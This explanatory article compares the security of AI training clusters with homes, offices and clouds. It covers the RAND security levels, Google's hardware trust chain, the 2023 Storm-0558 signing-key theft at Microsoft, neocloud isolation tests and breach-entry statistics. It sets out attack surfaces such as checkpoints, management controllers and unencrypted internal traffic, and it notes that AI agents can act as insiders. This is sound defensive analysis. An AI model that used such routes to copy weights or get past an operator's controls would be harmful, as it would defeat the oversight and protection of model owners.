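# How secure data centres are compared with other computing environments, and why AI training clusters attract thieves and saboteurs

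## The computing environments, the attackers and the parts of a training cluster

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and their power supply, cooling and network links. AI developers have filled a growing number of data centres with accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) or, at Google, tensor processing units (TPUs). A training cluster consists of thousands of accelerators joined by a fast internal network and working on one job. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, represent hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, data and labour, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center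 Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 security experts.

Anyone judging how well an AI training cluster is protected first needs to decide which attackers to consider and which computing environments to compare it with. A cluster can be much harder to enter than an ordinary office and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

### The environments

Household devices are the phones, laptops and routers that people buy and run for themselves, usually with nobody else looking after them. A company network connects employees' computers, mail, shared files and perhaps a room of servers on the premises, and an IT department sets the rules for all of them. A public cloud account lets a customer rent computing and storage in someone else's data centre and control it over the internet with passwords, keys and settings. The operator's data centre, on which the account depends,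 consists of the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps one customer's work apart from another's.

News reports often fail to distinguish a customer's account from the data centre that hosts it. If a company leaves its rented storage open to the internet and a stranger copies the files, the data has leaked "from the cloud", but the stranger did not have to get past the operator's guards or tamper with its machines. An assessor who counts that leak against the data centre gets the comparison wrong, as does one who treats the operator's guards as evidence that the customer's account is secure.

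Data centres also differ in who runs them. A hyperscaler is a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that runs very large data centres and designs much of the hardware and software in them. Google's June 2024 description of its infrastructure lists server boards, networking equipment and a security chip called Titan among the company's own designs. A neocloud is a newer and usually smaller company whose main business is renting out accelerators. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius among the leaders and puts the sector's 2025 revenue above $25 billion. In a colocation site, one company owns the building, power and cooling, and another owns the computers inside. Some AI laboratories also build their own clusters.

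These categories overlap a good deal. According to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, hyperscalers accounted for 48 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, other colocation for 20 per cent, and companies' own premises for 32 per cent, down from 56 per cent in 2018. But hyperscalers had built and owned the buildings for only "almost 60%" of their share, and leased the rest. Purpose-built sites with a single owner, which people tend to picture when they hear "hyperscale security", therefore hold less than 29 per cent of world capacity. Leasing need not mean weak protection, but it does mean that a second company has staff on the site. Inside other companies' buildings, Google runs its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors in addition to the landlord's.

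Hyperscalers rent from neoclouds too. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* attributes this to construction time, since a large traditional data centre takes two to four years to build, which is too slow to meet demand. An assessor may therefore learn little from a contract with a hyperscaler about whose machines will do the work.

A laboratory's own cluster can also be a mixed environment, because other companies may use it. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the chips at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page the research group updated in late November 2026, lists Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection as users alongside SpaceXAI. Anthropic competes with SpaceXAI in building frontier models, so its work at the site has to be protected from SpaceXAI, which has a commercial interest in it, as well as from outsiders.

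### Who secures what

A cloud operator and its customers divide the work of securing the cloud. The *Shared Responsibility Model* published by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, assigns security "of" the cloud to Amazon and security "in" the cloud to the customer. Amazon secures the buildings, the hardware, the network and the virtualisation layer, which is the software that lets several customers' systems run on one physical machine. The customer secures its own data and applications and controls who may log in.

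The division of security duties between AWS and the customer depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual server must update its operating system, maintain the programs installed on it and configure the firewall. A customer who rents managed storage leaves the operating system to AWS, but still decides who may open the files and how to encrypt them. With either service, AWS and the customer each patch their own systems and train their own employees. AWS is solely responsible for physical protection. Customers cannot post their own guards, and AWS refers them to its control and compliance documents for evidence of the protection it provides.

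AI adds another party. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared AI data centres. Users want their data kept private from everyone else. Model owners want to keep their weights and algorithms from users and the operator. The operator has to assume that a customer's code might attack the machines. When a colocation landlord, a chip maker that writes the accelerators' built-in software and a contractor that maintains the cooling are also involved, a weakness could go unnoticed because each company believes another is watching for it. IAPS counts weaknesses that several vendors and providers share the duty to defend against among the most urgent to fix.

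An assessor therefore needs to list, for every component, who owns it, who updates it, who reads its logs, and who would have to tell whom after a break-in.

### Inside a training cluster

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side of an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. They leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort, so a full inspection has to cover those as well.

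Each server holds several accelerators, and the servers sit in racks. Each accelerator is packaged with its own high-bandwidth memory, which during training holds weights, training data and gradients, the corrections that the job computes at every step. A server also contains an ordinary processor, network cards and storage controllers. Most of these parts run firmware, which is software built into the component. Firmware works below the operating system, so reinstalling the operating system does not remove malicious changes to the firmware.

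The internal network turns the servers into one machine. At each training step, every accelerator does its share of the work, then exchanges gradients with the others so that every part of the job continues from the same updated model. The clusters behind frontier models contain hundreds of thousands of chips, according to IAPS. Fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect accelerators within a rack, and networks such as InfiniBand connect the racks. Security engineers call this internal traffic east-west, and traffic in and out of the building north-south. Defenders traditionally put their inspection points at the edge of the network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank review of existing standards, says that the great majority of traffic in a training cluster never reaches the edge, and that its volume makes the usual methods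 of dividing a network and inspecting its traffic much less useful.

The internal network can also extend beyond a single site. Microsoft has joined data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train models together. Guo and Tomlinson note that such links carry internal traffic over long distances, where attackers may try to intercept it.

Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. In a cluster of this size hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed server can halt a run that has been going for weeks, so the operators save often and resume from the latest good copy. But a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation stresses. Frequent saving therefore gives a thief more copies to steal and makes an extra copy harder to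 notice. Data transfer nodes, which sit near the storage, move datasets in and results out. Some high-security sites limit the rate at which data can pass through these nodes. A limit on outgoing data is called an egress limit.

The management plane is the set of networks, controllers and programs that administrators use to start, configure, update and repair everything else. It includes the scheduler that assigns work to servers, the system that distributes firmware updates, and the baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC is a small computer on the server's board that can switch the server on and off, change its start-up settings and install firmware, even when the main operating system is not running. Administrators need this remote control because they cannot attend to thousands of machines in person. An intruder who gains the same control may be able to spread from one machine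 across the cluster, so the Foundation for American Innovation recommends giving the management plane the protection reserved for an organisation's most sensitive networks.

A training cluster also depends on the equipment that powers and cools its chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that the computing equipment at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle will have about 1,037 megawatts of operating capacity in November 2026, and Colossus 2 about 946. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The controllers for pumps, chillers and switchgear are operational technology, the engineers' term for computers that act on physical equipment. Some laboratories now generate power too. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant for its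 systems. An AI company's security team then has to defend a power station as well, because anyone who can switch it off can stop the computing that depends on it.

The last parts of the cluster are the people who use it and the laptops and other devices they connect with. Researchers mostly work elsewhere, in offices or at home, and reach the cluster through its access zone, which checks who they are and what they may do. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on the highest level of protection, said in a May 2025 talk that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own machines, though she expected laboratories to move them back into the data centre (Thiergart 2025, *Security*).

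A laboratory can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, but it cannot protect its know-how in the same way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods that make models better or cheaper to build. These insights exist in code on developers' drives, in documents, in chat messages and in employees' heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in conversation. The security of household and office environments therefore matters even when the data centre's own security is excellent.

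### Training and serving

Training builds a model. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. The two jobs use similar hardware and may share a site. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one that may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models.

Training and serving systems are exposed to different attacks. A training run has few legitimate users, reads data in large batches, writes frequent checkpoints and doesn't inherently need to accept questions from the public. A serving system takes outside requests all day. It handles many small requests at once through an AI gateway, which checks each one and routes it to a server. This access allows attacks that aren't possible against a closed training run, such as sending the model huge numbers of questions and training an imitation on the answers.

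Serving is easier to defend than training in one respect, because the weights of a finished model no longer need to change. An operator can place them behind a narrow interface that accepts questions and returns answers without giving anyone direct access to the file. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the source of the scale described below, most uses of the weights do not require unrestricted read access to all of them. Weights are harder to isolate this way during training, since the job must rewrite them at each step and engineers need ways to examine a run that goes wrong. The RAND study treats training, research on trained models, internal use, public access and installation at another organisation as separate environments to protect. If a laboratory guards its training run well but copies the result into a poorly guarded research system, the model is as exposed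 as that system.

### A stolen model, a corrupted run, a stopped run

Security specialists sort harm under confidentiality, integrity and availability. The distinction is old, and it fits training clusters well.

Confidentiality means that only permitted people can read something, so stealing a model breaches it. The owner still has the weights and the cluster still works, so there may be no visible sign of the theft, and later repairs cannot recover the stolen copy. Thiergart adds that a thief can remove the safety training that the developer put in before release.

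Integrity means that data and programs are what their owner believes them to be. Someone who alters the training data, a checkpoint or the software of a run can leave the laboratory with a model that performs worse or behaves in ways nobody intended. Such damage is hard to recognise, partly because it can also happen by accident. Some defective chips, for example, pass factory testing and then make arithmetic errors without reporting them. Guo and Tomlinson list this fault, called silent data corruption, among the threats to AI data centres. A strange result is therefore only weak evidence of an attack, and finding a plausible technical explanation does little to rule one out.

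Availability means that a system works when its owner needs it. The simplest failure is a stopped training run, where the power fails or an intruder disables the servers, and expensive accelerators sit idle. Everyone notices a stopped run, and if good checkpoints survive, the laboratory loses time and money but keeps the model.

Protecting one of these can harm another. An operator who suspects an intruder would normally disconnect the affected machines. In a training cluster that may mean halting the run, which causes the loss of availability that a saboteur might have wanted. The Foundation for American Innovation says this lost computing time complicates both containment and recovery.

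### The attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. An exploit is the technique or program that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has issued a fix. Zero-days are rare, and many attacks do not need one. According to RAND, the breach of the password-manager company LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in a media program. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

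A stolen credential is a password, key or login token that an attacker has obtained. The attacker may not need a software flaw, because the system accepts the login as valid. An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, contractor or administrator, who abuses it or exposes something by mistake. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders. These are programs that act on their own inside the company's systems, with permissions much like an employee's.

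IAPS names China and Russia as examples of sophisticated adversaries that may want to steal intellectual property or sabotage AI systems that armed forces, industry or infrastructure depend on. Criminals and disgruntled employees have different aims and far fewer resources. RAND's scale ranks attacks from all these groups in five classes of operational capacity (OC) and pairs each class with a security level (SL) meant to stop it. The figures below come from the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce from the 2024 study.

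| Class | Typical attacker | Rough size of one operation | Matching level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
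| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

The budget for an operation grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The first four security levels "likely" stop their attackers, whereas RAND's researchers claim only that SL5 plausibly does. The OC classes describe operations rather than organisations. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Deciding whether a given cluster is one of those targets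 requires a judgement about the attacker's priorities, which an inspection of the building cannot reveal.

Insiders fit the scale awkwardly. A senior researcher acting alone has far less money than a syndicate, but RAND's researchers grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same. The defences only partly overlap, so a laboratory could protect itself well against outside criminals and describe itself as close to SL3 while having few defences against its own staff.

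The 2024 levels also cover only the theft of weights. RAND left integrity and availability out of the study's scope, so a high level does not show that a cluster can withstand sabotage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later built a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights, so a claim that a cluster "is at SL3" is ambiguous unless it names the asset. They point out that a laboratory might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

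## How defences differ between homes, offices and large data centres

Many of the best computer defences are expensive to develop but cheap to replicate. If designing a safer server board costs $50 million, the design adds $50 to the cost of each server for a company with a million of them, but $100,000 for a medium-sized firm with 500, which is several times the price of an ordinary server. The largest data centre operators can therefore afford controls that offices cannot, while households rely on the protections manufacturers build into their devices.

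The table compares eight controls. Its home and company columns describe typical practice, though some companies do much better. The last column is based on Google's own account of its infrastructure.

| Control | Home | Ordinary company | Hyperscaler (Google's account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of hardware | Whatever the shop or internet provider supplied | Standard servers and laptops from large makers | Boards and network equipment of its own design, with parts from vetted vendors |
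| Checks at start-up | Good on recent phones and laptops, weak or absent on many routers and cameras | The maker's built-in checks, whose results few people read | A security chip checks the start-up code; a machine that fails cannot join the production network |
| Identity of machines and staff | Passwords, often reused | Staff accounts with a second login step; some machines trusted because they are on the office network | A cryptographic identity for every machine and service; physical security keys for all staff |
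| Patching | Automatic on phones; on many routers only if the owner acts | On the IT department's schedule, with delays for old programs | Automatic across the fleet |
| Isolation between users | One network for everything | Some separation between departments | Several layers between customers on shared machines, and more for riskier work |
| Monitoring | None | Office hours, or a hired service | A security team on duty at all hours |
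| Physical access | A front door | Badges and a locked server room | Biometric checks, metal detectors, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection |
| Who pays for a failure | Often a stranger whom the hijacked device attacks | The company and its customers | The operator loses trust and business; its customers lose their data |

The last row helps to explain the others. A household may never notice that its router is attacking someone else, so it has little reason to replace the router.

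### Household devices

Home router makers stop supplying software updates after some years, but the routers keep working. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malicious software from hundreds of American home and small-office routers. The vast majority were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, had sent its traffic through the routers so that it appeared to come from ordinary American addresses. The FBI had no update to install on the unsupported models. It also blocked the routers' contact with the attackers, but restarting a router removed the block.

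In September 2024 the FBI and its partner agencies described a botnet (a collection of hijacked devices) controlled by a Chinese company. That June it had contained more than 260,000 routers, cameras, storage boxes and similar devices. The agencies thought that the makers still supported many of them, so replacing old equipment would have solved only part of the problem. Owners of supported devices would also have needed to install updates.

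Some devices are already unsafe when people buy them. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices, such as cheap television boxes, that ran an uncertified version of Android. The FBI had warned a month earlier that criminals put malicious software on some of these products before anyone bought them.

Phones and laptops from the large makers are much better protected than home routers, but researchers who work from home often connect them through a router that has been neglected. An attacker who controls household routers can send a login attempt through one in the researcher's city, so that it appears to come from the expected place. A laboratory that treats a familiar location as a sign of a genuine user is therefore relying on routers it has never inspected.

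### Google's design, step by step

Google (2024) begins its description of the Titanium hardware in its data centres with the threat from people who have legitimate access to the building, such as technicians who must open servers to repair them. A dishonest technician could remove a drive, plug in a malicious device or attach a debugging tool that reads data as the processor handles it. Someone could also plant a hidden flaw in the firmware at the factory or in transit.

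Google's defence against these attacks starts with the circuit board, which it designs itself. Google can therefore leave out debugging ports, make the console socket read-only, and have the board signal when someone inserts or removes a connector. It can also trace where the board came from. An ordinary company buys a board designed for thousands of customers, some of whom want those ports. It could ask for a special version, but manufacturers would rarely make one for an order of a few hundred servers.

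The next step is the root of trust, a hardware component that checks whether a machine starts with approved software. Google's Titan chip sits between the memory that stores the start-up code and the parts that run it, including the main processor and the baseboard management controller. The machine verifies a digital signature on each piece of start-up software, and a machine that fails the check cannot enter the production environment. This stops an intruder who has altered the firmware to keep access after the operating system is reinstalled. Titan also rejects versions that Google has withdrawn, even if they are correctly signed. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall an old version with a known flaw and exploit it.

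Someone with physical access to the board can tamper with the wiring between a separate security chip and the processor. Google therefore also uses Caliptra, an open-source root of trust built into the silicon of processors and accelerators. Ordinary companies can get some of the same protection, because many servers now come with a security chip and signed start-up code. But each manufacturer holds the signing keys and decides which versions of the code are approved, so a company with equipment from ten manufacturers has to rely on all ten.

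Google then gives each server its own identity, tied to its security chip and the software it has started. Only machines running the intended software and firmware receive credentials for the production network. A rogue server plugged into a rack gets none, and Google can revoke a compromised machine's identity centrally. The scheme works because the fleet consists of tens of thousands of nearly identical machines, which automated systems can check against a short list of approved states. An office can issue certificates to its laptops, but it would struggle to define a correct state for everything on its network, because it also has printers, ageing servers and programs that run on only one version of Windows.

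On a traditional company network, a program inside the firewall can often reach many others simply because it is inside. At Google, each call from one service to another carries proof of who is calling, and the owner of a service lists the callers it will accept. Requests for personal data are also checked against the user involved. When Gmail asks the Contacts service for an address book, it presents a short-lived ticket showing which user it is acting for, and Contacts can refuse to return anyone else's data. These checks prevent an intruder who takes over one service from moving freely to the next, which is known as lateral movement. Google could build this because it wrote the programs at both ends of the call. A normal company buys most of its programs from different suppliers and cannot rewrite them to check each other's tickets.

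The last step controls which code may run. Google services must be built from specific source code that has passed review and testing. An automatic check called Binary Authorization for Borg enforces this at deployment (Borg is the system that assigns work to Google's machines). An engineer acting alone, or a thief using that engineer's account, cannot secretly put an altered program into service, and every running program can be traced to its source code. Most companies never see the source code of the programs they run. They can insist on programs signed by the supplier, but they still depend on the supplier's defences. In 2020, attackers altered the build process at the software company SolarWinds, which then delivered malicious code to selected customers (Uren, 2024, *CSRB Lashes Microsoft’s ‘Cascade of Security Failures’ + Supply Chain Compromises*).

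Google also prepares for some of these controls to fail. If its metal detectors miss a technician carrying out a drive, the data should still be unreadable, because Google encrypts the drives and does not store the keys permanently on the machines that use them. A second authorised person must approve certain sensitive actions.

All this comes from Google's 2024 description of its own controls. An assessor can learn from it what each control should do, but not how often the control fails or how evenly Google applies it across several generations of hardware.

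Google's protections have two limits that matter especially for AI. First, Google encrypts traffic between workloads inside its data centres, but it exempts some high-performance workloads whose traffic stays within the physical security of the site. Training is an obvious candidate for exemption, since encryption could slow the constant exchange of gradients. Exempted traffic relies on guards and locked doors for protection. Second, Google's code review covers only its own code. A laboratory that rents Google's accelerators runs its own training programs on them, and it decides whether a second person reviews those programs.

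### One stolen key at Microsoft

Microsoft, another hyperscaler, had a serious security failure in 2023. The main public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government had set up to investigate major cyber incidents.

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a piece of data that other services accept in place of a password. The identity system signs the token with a key, and a mail server, for example, checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can make tokens for any account on a service that accepts that key, without knowing a password or touching the user's computer. Storm-0558, a group that several sources link to the Chinese state, obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in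 2016.

Microsoft had planned to retire this old key in March 2021 but delayed. It replaced keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after a replacement caused a large outage. It also had no system to alert staff to old keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checking software let tokens signed with it open company and government mailboxes too. Together, these mistakes gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

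The group limited the damage by choosing to use this access sparingly. It read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft told the Board that the key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud applications.

A good monitoring team at the State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed in its own data centre. The department had paid for a premium licence with more detailed logs, and its analysts had written their own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. Few other victims, if any, had those logs. When the Commerce Department later asked for its records, Microsoft could not supply the full history because it had not collected that data for customers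 without the licence.

Microsoft took ten days to realise that the tokens were forgeries, and by March 2024 it still did not know how the key had got out. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation, that a crashed system had left a copy of the key in a file which the attackers later reached. It soon found that it had no evidence of such a file, but corrected the statement only six months later, after repeated questions from the Board, leaving customers misinformed in the meantime.

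Storm-0558 had also entered Microsoft's corporate network earlier, in 2021, through the computer of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. The device was probably compromised before the purchase. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected with the stolen key but has no direct evidence. A hyperscaler has offices, laptops and newly acquired firms like any other large company, and how well its data centres are separated from them depends on its network design.

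The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on a comparison with other cloud providers, which it found had redesigned their identity systems after Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Investigators link that campaign to the group behind the later intrusion.

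Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry. It also replaces keys automatically wherever it can. AWS avoids such tokens in its main access system. Instead, the customer signs each request, and the signature authorises only that one action, so a thief who copies it gains little. Oracle requires every customer to have a separate key pair, so a stolen key doesn't open everyone's data. The Board lists automatic replacement, records of issued tokens and separate keys for each customer among the measures that would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the attack. It learned about the three rivals' practices in meetings with the companies, where it could question them, but it did not report testing their systems.

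Microsoft was as large as any of these rivals, so scale cannot explain the difference. The Board blamed management decisions at Microsoft that gave security investment too low a priority.

Scale did help with the repair. Once Microsoft cancelled the key, Storm-0558 lost access to every victim and went back to phishing, which uses deceptive messages to obtain logins. The FBI had to reach hundreds of routers one by one to achieve less. If the 22 organisations had run their own mail servers, no single key would have opened all of them, but each would have had to find and fix its own flaws without a warning from the State Department's analysts. A fair comparison would count both how often each arrangement fails and how many people each failure hurts, and one intrusion gives only a single example of that harm.

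Opinions on Microsoft's response were divided when the review appeared. Uren wrote that the company had fixed the particular weakness and then returned to business as usual. In the comment *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Board member Joyce (2024) reported a significant effort by the company to improve basic security.

Many of the changes Microsoft has reported since then directly address the errors of 2023. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company has moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, devices that use a key without releasing it, and now replaces the keys automatically. It has also moved the service that signs consumer tokens to confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory so that even the operator's administrators should not be able to read it. By November 2025, it had made the same move for about 95 per cent of the machines that sign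 tokens for its business customers.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports that logins that resist phishing now protect 99.97 per cent of the combinations of user and device at the company, and that Microsoft has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources. These figures count the controls Microsoft has installed and do not show whether its staff would now notice a forged token. The remaining 0.03 per cent could matter too, since one engineer's computer was enough in 2021. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) covers the whole programme, which the company announced in November 2023. It lists only three objectives as having reached their target, with three close and twelve having made significant progress.

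### Neoclouds

Neoclouds usually have much less experience than hyperscalers in keeping customers isolated from one another. Most of the public evidence on their security comes from SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that tests GPU clouds. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. The testers acted as ordinary customers with some technical skill and looked for publicly known flaws, some more than three years old.

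Security testers found failures in the isolation between customers at several providers. On one internal network, they could list 532 names and endpoints, including other customers' machines. At another provider, the monitoring system used a single access key that could read every customer's measurements, including those of banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, the provider ran customers' work on shared machines, against the software maker's advice, and had left some of that software without updates for more than two years. Together, these errors let one customer run programs inside another customer's system, which the testers demonstrated using two accounts of their own. Google's layers of defence are meant to prevent roughly this kind of attack.

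Several providers did have a second layer. They ran customers' work in containers, which separate programs that share one operating system, and put each container inside a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. The testers broke out of the container but were still inside the virtual machine, where they stopped.

Nanos and colleagues also found that only a handful of providers had an automatic system for following security notices. The others mostly patched once a month or less often, which is slow now that AI models help attackers turn published flaws into working attacks. The researchers knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, as several hyperscalers do.

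The tests are imperfect evidence, partly because SemiAnalysis sells research on the same industry and left most of the providers unnamed, so customers cannot look up their results. The providers also chose to hand over the clusters, so the sample may leave out those with the weakest security. One provider's result may look worse than what its paying customers receive, because it said a network key was missing only because it had hurried to deliver the test machines before finishing its normal preparations. Still, because outsiders ran the tests, they are stronger evidence of whether one customer can reach another than a company's description of itself. The providers fixed the reported problems, or confirmed in writing that they were doing so, within the 90 days that SemiAnalysis allowed.

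Hyperscalers also failed some checks. Microsoft's Azure ran an accelerator driver older than the recommended minimum, but it met other version requirements that a lower-rated provider failed.

SemiAnalysis's overall ratings can differ from its findings on security because security is only one of its ten criteria, alongside others such as price, reliability and availability. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers in September and gave medals to only 19. Two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, hold the highest rank, Platinum. Google Cloud and Oracle are below them in Gold, and Azure has moved to Silver. SemiAnalysis has also described its ratings as relative, so a provider can rise because others are worse. It rates the managed cluster that a customer rents and doesn't directly test how well anyone runs the building. A Platinum provider could therefore have strong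 or mediocre protection against thieves, and Azure's Silver is little evidence of how good Microsoft's guards are or how well it protects its signing keys.

*Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and would trust only one with customers' work. Wendell wrote that some of the others "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms" or of physical security. This is one buyer's opinion, and the neocloud he trusted appears to be Nebius, which Databricks had already chosen as a supplier. But his opinion is consistent with SemiAnalysis's tests, and it also covers the physical security of the buildings, which SemiAnalysis did not test directly.

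The largest AI laboratories rent from neoclouds on different terms. According to Nanos and colleagues, they take whole machines without the provider's software, insist that nothing on the network be trusted by default, and generally let the provider's staff read the state of the systems but not change it. These terms remove many of the dangers of sharing a server with strangers. The laboratory must then do much of the work that Google's engineers do for Google, including patching and control over code. It still depends on the neocloud for the building, for the hardware's history before delivery, and to separate correctly any network it shares with other customers.

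## How intruders get in

SemiAnalysis's testers started from accounts the providers had given them. Real intruders have to find their own way in, and most public knowledge of how they do it comes from people who investigate breaches. Two annual reports are the main sources.

### The two main collections of cases

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecoms company, covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, with victims in 145 countries. It counts an event as a breach only if data is known to have reached an unauthorised party. The cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate intrusions. In 31 per cent of the breaches, the intruder's first known step was to exploit a software flaw, up from 20 per cent in the previous report. Phishing accounted for 16 per cent, stolen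 credentials for 13 per cent and pretexting for 6 per cent. Pretexting is a live deception, as when a caller poses as an employee and persuades the help desk to reset a password.

These percentages leave out breaches that began with a mistake or with an insider's misuse of access, such as an employee copying secret files, which has happened at AI companies. The figure for credentials fell from 22 per cent in a single year, partly because Verizon began to count pretexting separately. Without that change it would have been 16 per cent. Intruders used stolen credentials at some point in 39 per cent of breaches, often after entering by another route, so looking only at the first step underestimates how much passwords and keys matter.

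Mandiant, the part of Google that companies call in after an intrusion, based *M-Trends 2026* (2026) on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Exploiting security flaws was the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32 per cent of the cases in which Mandiant could identify the route. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the victim, came second at 11 per cent.

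The two figures for exploited flaws, 31 and 32 per cent, are not as close as they look, because Mandiant includes insiders in its total. Without them, its figure would be about 34 per cent. The similarity is still some evidence that both figures are roughly right, since Mandiant is not on Verizon's list of contributors. But the two datasets are probably not fully independent, because a few large campaigns against widely used business software, such as Microsoft's SharePoint, could have added cases to both.

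Neither collection is a random sample. Mandiant's cases come from organisations that hire an outside specialist, so they probably involve larger victims and more serious intrusions. Verizon calls its collection a convenience sample and warns that it may contain too much ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for ransom), because those cases are easy to find. Verizon also gathered more cases in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns this time, which may explain some of the rise from 20 to 31 per cent. Both collections miss break-ins that nobody has noticed, which matters to anyone worried about the quiet copying of a model.

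### Cloud accounts

Mandiant also reports separately on cloud compromises, which it defines as intrusions into a target organisation's cloud environment. The routes are very different.

| First way in | All investigations | Cloud compromises |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Compromise of a third party | 5% | 17% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
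| Insider | 6% | 14% |
| Other routes | 31% | 9% |

Deceived employees, stolen logins, suppliers and insiders together account for 85 per cent of the cloud cases and 37 per cent of all cases. The first column includes the cloud cases, so the difference between intrusions inside and outside the cloud must be somewhat larger than the table shows.

One reason for the difference is that a company with its own mail server has to patch it, and an outsider can attack any flaw the company hasn't patched. If the company moves its mail to a cloud service, the operator does the patching, but employees still need to log in from anywhere, so anyone with a stolen password can reach the login page.

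Many companies add a second login step, known as multi-factor authentication (MFA), so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Attackers often get round it by deceiving people. Mandiant describes a criminal group, overlapping with the one the press calls Scattered Spider, whose members phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked for changes to passwords and MFA settings. Another group persuaded employees to approve an attacker-controlled application that looked like legitimate business software and could then collect the company's data.

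Intruders can also get in through connections between programs. When a company links two online services, one usually receives a token that gives it access to the other. These tokens often stay valid after the user logs out, and a thief who uses one may not have to pass the second login step. Tokens can also grant more access than the program needs. Mandiant describes one type of error in which a program that only needed to read logs could also change or delete stored data.

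A supplier that holds access tokens for hundreds of customers is an attractive target. In 2025, attackers stole the tokens of Drift, an add-on for the customer-records service Salesforce, and used them to take data from Drift's customers. Verizon names Google, Zscaler and Cisco among the companies whose Salesforce accounts the attackers entered. Google's security chips and laser-based intrusion detection did not help, because Google was using another company's service. According to Mandiant, the attackers also downloaded code repositories and searched them for more keys. At an AI laboratory, such a repository could give a thief both a way into the training cluster and some of the algorithmic insights worth stealing from it.

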